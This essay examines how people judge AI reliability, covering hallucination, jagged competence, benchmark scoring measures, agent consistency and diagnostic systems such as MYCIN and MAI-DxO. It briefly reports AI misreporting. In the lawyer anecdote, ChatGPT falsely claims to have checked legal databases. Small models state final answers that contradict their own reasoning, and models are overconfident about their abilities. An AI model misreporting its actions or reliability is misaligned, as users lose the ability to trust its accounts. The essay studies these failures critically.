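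People also judge a claim by whether its content is plausible. Magnus thinks this still works for rejecting absurd claims. ChatGPT told him that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even someone who doesn't know the thesis can see that two of the names are wrong. But he warns against accepting a claim because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot may not mark its guesses as guesses. The film questions support this warning, because almost any colour would be plausible for a cartoon turtle. He may be too hopeful about absurd claims, though. People in the health experiment found even "ridiculous" misinformation more credible when the chatbot was chatty. This doesn't mean that they believed it, but it suggests that a chatbot's style can make people less likely to reject absurd claims.

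Magnus is least convincing when he argues that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, leaves you little better off than asking once. His example is a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had checked them in legal databases, which it could not do, and a judge later fined the lawyer and a colleague for citing cases that did not exist. But asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is different from asking the original question again. Asking again exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, and comparing two answers reduced errors in later tests by Kalai and colleagues.

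Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although these people may also be more careful in other ways. Comparing sources can help even when neither is very good. In the population quiz, two sources were each right about 63% of the time, but when they agreed, they were right 70% of the time. Comparison fails when the answers share a mistake, as when Gemma 2 repeatedly named BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus.

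Magnus also doubts that people will bother to look further. The evidence on this is mixed. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended mainly on the user, with some people always checking and others never doing so. In the health experiment, nearly half of participants checked the information when they could. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to verify the claim, and a small warning icon made no difference by itself. People who choose to click may be more suspicious to begin with, but the icon's failure still suggests that the warnings some companies print under every answer do little by themselves.

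The remaining method is to test a source on what you already know and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, which here does not mean that a system's confidence matches its accuracy. The method often works with people, because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but go badly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name.

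The mathematics of hallucination suggests an explanation for this. Language models are most likely to hallucinate about facts that seldom appear in their training text, which are often facts the user doesn't know. Someone who tests a chatbot on familiar topics before asking about an obscure one is therefore likely to see its most accurate answers just before it starts producing false ones. People still generalise from a model's earlier answers, and researchers can measure how well they do it.

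## From one right answer to the next: how people predict where a model will succeed

If you watch a stranger solve a calculus problem, you will probably trust them to add up a bill. This is reasonable, because schools teach arithmetic before calculus and because human abilities tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to "general intelligence". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single shared factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

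Language models' scores correlate even more strongly. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. The factor may be weakening. On four tests, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived, though the later figure comes from only four models.

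These figures compare models with one another, so they don't show that a model that can do calculus can also do arithmetic. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on multivariable calculus, and 20, 30 and 40 on single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model does much worse on the easier subject. A strong shared factor helps someone choose between models, but it isn't enough to predict which questions the chosen model will get right.

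### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements of this kind. Participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

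For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, since a right answer about a sitcom, for example, is no evidence that a model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that wrong answers are more influential.

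Some participants revised their expectations sensibly and were still wrong. Those who saw Meta's Llama 2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it keep track of footballers swapping positions, but it then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

People seem to be better at making these predictions about other people than about models. In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, participants' confidence matched what people could do more closely than what models could do. Participants did not know whether each answer came from a person or a model, so prejudice about AI can't explain the difference.

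In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people assume whatever is hard for them is also hard for a machine. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. People predicting its results still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected predictions about a person.

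This assumption can lead people to overuse an AI system. In another experiment, participants assigned problems either to people or to an AI system and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would get 72% right, compared with 66% for giving the AI everything. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like style, but only 15% did when it appeared as a "black box". The human-like presentation apparently made participants more willing to generalise from the AI's successes.

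It can also make them give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave useful answers. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were stranger than others. Asked about brands of car seat, for instance, a chatbot might explain where to install one or, more strangely, recommend baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Humphreys's view that we should have less confidence in a source that calls a cube a hippopotamus may therefore apply better to people than to chatbots.

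People also expect a machine's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics and estimate how well a partner had done. The partner was either a person or an AI system with about the same accuracy in each subject. Participants expected the AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely related than the person's. Even participants who had seen their partner's scores on up to 16 sets of questions expected this.

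Some researchers use language models to stand in for people in psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that these researchers, too, can see human-like answers on one task and expect them on related ones. It cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

### When people choose the questions

A standard test has a fixed set of questions, but people decide for themselves what to ask a model, and their choice depends on what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure a model's performance in use as

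Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*),

summed over all questions *x*. Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of model *f*'s work that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. On a standard test, the shares would be the same for every model.

In their example, Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A's owner soon sees its limits and uses it only for arithmetic, so it is right 100% of the time. B's owner sees it succeed at the harder kind of calculus and assumes it can do all mathematics. If B's work is divided equally among the three subjects, its performance is

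⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 67%.

B can do everything A can and more, so it would do at least as well as A on any fixed test. It does worse here because its owner uses it for the wrong things.

The percentages don't measure how much work each model does. Suppose each subject has 100 questions. A answers 100 correctly, and its owner has to handle the other 200 another way. B answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100*c*, so B is the better choice if *c* is less than 1. If B's owner stopped using it for single-variable calculus, it would score 200 whatever the value of *c*.

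Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the time. They used BERT to predict how confident people would be in each answer after seeing one other answer, then scored how well that predicted confidence fit each model's right and wrong answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

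This is weaker evidence against capable models than it sounds. Because the score weights mistakes so heavily, it depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in wrong answers. The scores imply that this confidence would average a little over 60% for both models. The score is also an average over mistakes, so it doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer of them. The result suggests that people would be no better at spotting GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, but not that GPT-4 would do more harm overall. All eight models are also now obsolete.

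The closest later test appears to be *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). It used scripted answers instead of a real model, so we can learn from it about people's expectations, but not about whether newer models fit them better. The 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. They saw the correct answer after every question.

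Participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting 90% accuracy would therefore begin the grammar task expecting accuracy about 9 to 12 points higher than someone who had finished expecting 60%. Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory.

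Biswas and colleagues think a rational person would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. The three accuracy levels in the experiment were unrelated, but a real model that is good at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at another. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable, though it is hard to know how much.

### Jagged intelligence

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this kind of uneven performance. A 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized a similar phrase, the "jagged technological frontier". Access to GPT-4 greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. Dreyfuss and Raux note that GPT-4 made these highly trained professionals less productive overall when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

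The economist Joshua Gans has turned the idea into a mathematical model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines every possible task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has learned the right answers at scattered points. Between two of these it makes the best estimate it can, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other. The true answers wander randomly in between, so the estimate is less reliable further from a known point. If a task is a distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

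*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error over the gap is a sixth of its length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between them alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which sags dangerously. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average they experience is

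0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If a bridge's pylons stand at random and its spans average 5 metres, a walker experiences an average span of 10 metres, because more of the walk is spent on long spans. The bridge is therefore unsuitable for someone who can tolerate an average of only 6. Similarly, a test that weights every subject equally can make a model look more reliable than its users find it, if they ask mostly about the subjects it has learned least about.

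That last condition may not hold. Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about well-covered subjects, as the traveller did when asking about national capitals, they will find a model more reliable than such a test suggests.

### What testing can teach a user

If users could see where the known points are, even the dangerous bridge would be useful. The walker's 6-metre limit corresponds to an error of 1, since the average error is a sixth of the span. By Gans's formula, the error stays below 1 everywhere on a short span, and within about 1.2 metres of either pylon on a long one. The walker could safely use about 4.3 of every 10 metres. Similarly, an AI system that is too unreliable to use for everything could still be worth using for 43% of tasks, if the user knew which ones.

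Users have to find out where a model succeeds by trying it. B's owner would discover the gap in its abilities by giving it a single-variable problem, and a few more would confirm it. Rare errors are much harder to find. A model that gets 1% of some class of questions wrong has a 74% chance of answering 30 of them in a row correctly, so a 30-question test could reassure someone for whom a 1% error rate is dangerous.

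From each test, a user also learns only about similar tasks, so the number of tests needed rises quickly as tasks vary in more ways. Gans's formulas imply that, where reliability is very uneven, halving a user's remaining uncertainty may take about 2^(*d*+1) times as many tests, where *d* is the number of ways in which tasks differ. That is four times as many if tasks differ in one way and 64 times as many if they differ in five. The formulas give only a minimum speed of learning for a systematic tester, who may learn faster. Still, they suggest why someone who uses a model for one routine job can come to know it well, while someone who uses it for many kinds of task may not.

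Careful users face a further problem, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Someone who has learned not to ask a model legal questions is safe from its errors, but won't benefit when a new version becomes good at such questions until they try it again. They also can't rely on the model to tell them what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. The models stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became much less so.

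### Whether stronger models close the gaps

This may matter less as models improve. If Model B's successor can also do single-variable calculus, its owner's careless inference becomes correct. Gans is less optimistic. In his model, adding known points at random leaves performance just as uneven in relative terms. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones.

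But a walker cares about how far the bridge sags, not whether some spans sag more than others. On a 4-metre span, the error reaches 1 only at the midpoint, so this walker can now cross safely without knowing where the pylons are. In Gans's model, more knowledge never makes any answer less reliable, and enough of it keeps the error within any fixed tolerance most of the time.

It also matters where the improvement happens. The table shows the effect of adding pylons to a 10-metre stretch of the original bridge.

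| Change | Resulting spans (metres) | Average span | Average the walker experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One pylon in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One pylon in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One pylon in each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Putting one pylon in the long span helps nearly as much as putting one in each span. But the ordinary average improves by the same amount wherever the one pylon goes, so a developer judged on that average would have no reason to put it where it helps most.

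*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI progress is concentrated where training data and tests are plentiful, and is slower in abilities such as noticing one's own mistakes or understanding other people. If so, the gaps follow a pattern, and some of the largest may last longest. The strongest models of 2026 still miss some questions that most people find easy.

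Even so, models can now complete much longer tasks. Mineault and colleagues compare GPT-4 with Anthropic's Mythos by how long a task would take a person. GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a four-minute task, and Mythos has the same chance with a 16-hour one, a 240-fold increase. Both models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long, so that length has risen from under a minute to about three hours. Users who still give the model one-hour tasks can rely on it far more than before, but if they move on to 16-hour tasks, they again face a 50% chance of failure.

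Better test scores alone therefore can't show that the gaps are closing where people rely on models. Researchers would need to record which answers people accept without checking, and have experts check them afterwards. They would then need to compare old and new models on the questions people used to trust models with and on the ones they trust them with now. Suppose 90% of the answers people accepted from the old model were right, and the new model gets 97% of the same questions right. If people now also trust the new model with harder questions, and only 90% of all the answers they accept are right, the old gaps have narrowed but the answers people accept are wrong as often as before.

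The researchers would also have to report serious mistakes separately, since the average could be good despite a cluster of them in medicine or law. Repeating the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models would show whether people have become less confident in the answers that turn out to be wrong, which accuracy figures don't measure.

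## Easy questions that the strongest models sometimes get wrong

AI systems can now prove famous theorems, but models from several companies have miscounted coffee mugs in a picture when asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, put 544 such questions to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly (2026) announced the test on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, along with a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

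The questions form 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the details but need the same skill. In one family, the seed is a picture of coloured writing, and the model has to name the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants use other pictures and are about third letters, vowels or second consonants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as a search engine.

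### Three scores for the same answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five out of six tries. Its score depends on the measure. "Pass@1", the share of single tries that are right, is 83%. "Pass@4", the chance that at least one of four tries drawn at random from the six is right, is 100%. "Pass^4", the chance that all four are right, is 33%.

To calculate the last two, imagine drawing four of the six answers at random. There are 15 ways to do this. Every draw includes a right answer, since only one answer is wrong, so pass@4 is 100%. Five of the 15 draws leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. In general, if *c* of the six answers are right,

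pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4)/15 and pass^4 = C(*c*, 4)/15,

where C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *m*.

| Right answers out of six | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is right half the time gets full marks on one measure and zero on the other. Zero is slightly too low, since a model with a 50% chance of being right each time would be right four times in a row about 6% of the time. Six answers give only a rough estimate for one question, but the errors in these estimates tend to cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions.

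Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying its four pass^4 scores, which gives the chance that all sixteen tries, four on each question, are right. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right, its family score is only 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓, or 33%. The family version of pass@4 is very lenient, since it is the chance that at least one of the sixteen tries is right. It reaches 100% if the model gets any one of the four questions right three times out of six, even if it always gets the other three questions wrong.

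### What the models scored

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average chance of getting all sixteen tries in a family right was 85.8%. All five got at least one of the sixteen right in every family. The table shows eight of the 18 models.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
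| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable when one error makes a whole family count as wrong. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models do better than this because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. The strict score also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on families. About four of those points come from safety filters that blocked some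 of its answers. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures, although a blocked answer can't mislead anyone.

The researchers conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they can solve nearly every family at least once. This conclusion depends on the lenient family score. By the researchers' own estimate, about half of the shortfall on families comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times. If a model always reads three signs correctly and always misreads the fourth, it has a general ability to read signs, but there is no evidence that it can read the fourth.

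### Whether asking again would reveal the error

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly vary from one try to the next. If its first answer to a question is wrong, the chance that three more tries would also be wrong is

(1 − 0.979)/(1 − 0.978) ≈ 95%.

The same calculation gives about 60% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Asking again was enough to show that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing a birthday. Astra, however, would seldom answer correctly if asked again, although its wrong answers might differ from one another.

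Rewording a question may reveal more. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but individual answers were much less stable. In the worst cases, models switched between right and wrong on more than 23% of questions. Models often answered correctly for at least one wording. Getting two different answers gives a user a reason to check them, though it doesn't show which is right.

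A second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it seems. In 122 of the question families in Humanity's First Exam, at least two of the 18 models failed at least one question. In 83 of those families, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. For example, 15 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle, but models rarely failed the other three questions in its family.

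### Pictures and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon sorted them again as a check and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem.

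Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as answers that were off by one. Near misses are hard for users to catch. A user would notice immediately if a model called a cube a hippopotamus, but would have to count the mugs in a picture to notice that the model had said five instead of four.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either missed a changed detail and answered a more familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, or accepted a false premise. For example, ChatGPT named a man who had supposedly walked across the Channel. The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text tasks. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. These models failed the third condition for reliance because they didn't report the result they had reached.

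Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Extra reasoning helps far more with mathematical and rule-following questions than with vision questions. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high, its family score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Extra reasoning presumably helps a model apply a rule letter by letter, but helps less when the model has misread a detail. The benefit also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score nearly doubled, from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon's did not improve.

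### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable system. They chose the variants in a similar way. The test therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, and the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

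Most of the scores are still useful for comparing models, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions. Among those 16, Claude Fable 5.1 had a family score of 49.7% and the next version, 5.2, scored 73.7%, so reliability on these questions can improve quickly.

The researchers checked that the seeds were easy for humans by giving each one to four people, who had only pen and paper or a plain notepad. If fewer than three answered a seed correctly, its family was dropped. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the key. It found so many faults that it may have missed a few. GPT-6.2 Astra consistently fails only about a dozen questions, so even a few faulty ones could noticeably affect its score.

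Even on the seeds that passed these checks, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on single tries. The researchers' selection favoured people, because they looked for questions that models had failed and dropped those that too many people failed. The comparison is rough because people answered only the seeds, but it doesn't suggest that the best models are worse than people at these tasks.

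The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried the variants. The closest available comparison is between four people answering once each and the model answering four times. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%, while GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of getting all four tries right on a question. Four people answering once may differ from one person answering four times, but the figures give no reason to expect a typical person to beat Astra over sixteen tries.

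Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found easiest were often the hardest for models (correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. People tend to expect machines to have trouble with the same questions they do, and anyone who relies on that expectation will choose the wrong answers to check.

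### Agents that can do a task but not every time

Inconsistency can do more damage when a model acts on its answers. The current version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered research questions using the web and files, and handled airline customers' requests. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data.

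Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the research questions. Agents often completed a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Most handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

The slow progress partly reflects how the researchers define reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

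(2*p* − 1)².

The consistency score equals 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also equals 1 for no successes, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Suppose a new model succeeds four times out of five on a task that the old one always failed. Accuracy on the task rises from 0% to 80% and pass^4 from 0% to 20%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from ability, and this formula does so. But someone who needs the task done is still better off with the new model.

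Their findings about confidence are more directly useful. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and recent models' ratings matched their average accuracy much better than older models' did. But on the research questions, the newer models were not noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures, and some were worse. A user could therefore have a good idea of how often the agent fails without knowing which results to check, like the traveller whose system reported 90.5% confidence in every answer.

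These models are older than most of those in Humanity's First Exam. The jump between versions of Claude Fable suggests that consistency may now be improving faster, at least on short questions.

### How uneven competence can arise in training

In Gans's model, uneven performance comes from gaps between the things a system has learned. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for other causes by training very small networks, with about 40,000 weights, on an artificial game with known right answers.

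In the game, a network sees a series of boards, each with five slots that hold numbers. Only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less turns a hidden switch off, 24 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it as it was. The switch determines how likely the next board's first slot is to have a low, middle or high total. The probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The network has to predict these probabilities.

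Tsiokos trained some networks only on the predictions, not the totals. This made the networks better at tracking the first slot's total, which the predictions require. Afterwards, a probe could read that total from a network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, whose totals the predictions never require, the figure fell from about 30% before training to 5–10%.

Even the useful part sometimes failed. The average prediction error was tiny, but after some specially constructed series of boards the probabilities were off by about 0.25, as much as if the switch were in the opposite position. In a later version of the experiment, over 90% of the boards that the networks misread had totals that differed from a cutoff by at most one.

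When Tsiokos trained networks both to make predictions and to calculate the totals, they often got a total right and still made a prediction that didn't fit it. Feeding the calculated totals directly into the prediction reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Three networks that had calculated all 1,555 test totals correctly got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right after one more training step on predictions alone.

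The networks in several of these comparisons had the same training data, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences between them. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that fits some of the results. It argues that training can change a network only by a limited amount and spreads these changes unevenly across abilities.

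Tsiokos studied one kind of game, with three networks in each condition, and leaves open whether large models fail for similar reasons. The same explanation could apply to the miscounted mugs, since a model can learn to describe most pictures well without counting anything exactly.

### Which score matters to the user

People often judge a system intelligent because of its best results. One proof of a hard theorem is good evidence of ability, however many attempts came before it. Pass@4 similarly counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. One correct attempt may be enough for a user who can recognise a right answer. For example, someone stuck on an anagram can ask for four solutions and keep the one that uses the right letters.

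Someone who can't check an answer needs to know how often a single try is right, while a company that leaves an agent to work unattended needs a long series of right answers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 97.8%, a system would answer 50 unrelated questions without an error only about a third of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody reviews its work.

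In terms of the four conditions, a system can therefore be competent in a subject and still get a question wrong, even one it is able to answer. This would matter less if the system gave a warning when it was likely to be wrong. When Anthropic's models failed questions in Humanity's First Exam, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not record how often the models hedged when they were right, so we don't know whether users should take hedging as a warning.

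## Diagnosis by machine: relying on a track record

Patients can rarely check a diagnosis, so they need to know how often its source is right. Researchers can measure this for a computer program by giving it cases and counting the right answers, without deciding whether the program thinks. They did this for MYCIN in 1979 and for Microsoft's MAI-DxO in 2026.

### A blind test of MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics. It asked about the patient and applied several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if a bacterium was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and did not hold the dye in a standard laboratory test, MYCIN treated this as evidence of strength 0.6 out of 1 that the bacterium was *Bacteroides*. A physician who doubted a conclusion could ask which rules had led to it.

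MYCIN did well in an early evaluation on blood infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* gives two reasons why the result was hard to interpret: the evaluation was not blinded, so opinions about computers could have biased it, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had MYCIN and nine human prescribers choose drugs for ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the choices without knowing which were MYCIN's, and found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford faculty specialists among the prescribers scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

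Eight judges rated each prescriber on ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, compared with 50 for the best specialist. That difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the result suggests that it prescribed about as well as the specialists. The low scores also show how much experts disagreed. If the best score was 65%, a rating of "unacceptable" often meant only that one specialist would have treated the patient differently.

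Hospitals never adopted MYCIN. A consultation meant answering a long series of typed questions at a time when few wards had a computer terminal. Ten cases of one disease were also little evidence for changing how a hospital works.

### How MAI-DxO makes a diagnosis

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses a language model instead of hand-written rules. Reuters explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that the system chooses questions about a patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

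*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), an early version of the research, describes how a single model plays all five doctors on a panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the panel is consistent.

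In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

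The researchers turned written medical records into exercises of this kind. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the recorded one and scores it from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 count as right. A 4 means a detail is missing but the treatment would stay largely the same.

*Science* published the final study in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Generalist physicians averaged 36.1% on the journal cases and 46.8% on the emergency cases. The physicians who scored 36.1% could consult textbooks and online references. Physicians without them got 22% of the journal cases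 right, EconoTimes reports in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The comparison favours the machine in some ways. The journal chooses cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally call in a specialist for them, but the study did not include teams of specialists. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version also varied widely, averaging 20% with a best score of 41%.

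Most of the machine's lead came from the underlying model. In the same 2025 tests, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the journal cases correctly. The panel raised accuracy only to 81.9%, but cut the average cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735. Other research suggests that the models are good at diagnosis. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's older model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases.

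### Why a record can be enough

According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to computer simulations and called it "computational reliabilism". Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so Durán and Formanek look for other signs that it is reliable, including tests of the program against measurements, results that survive small changes in the assumptions, a history of success and the judgement of experts.

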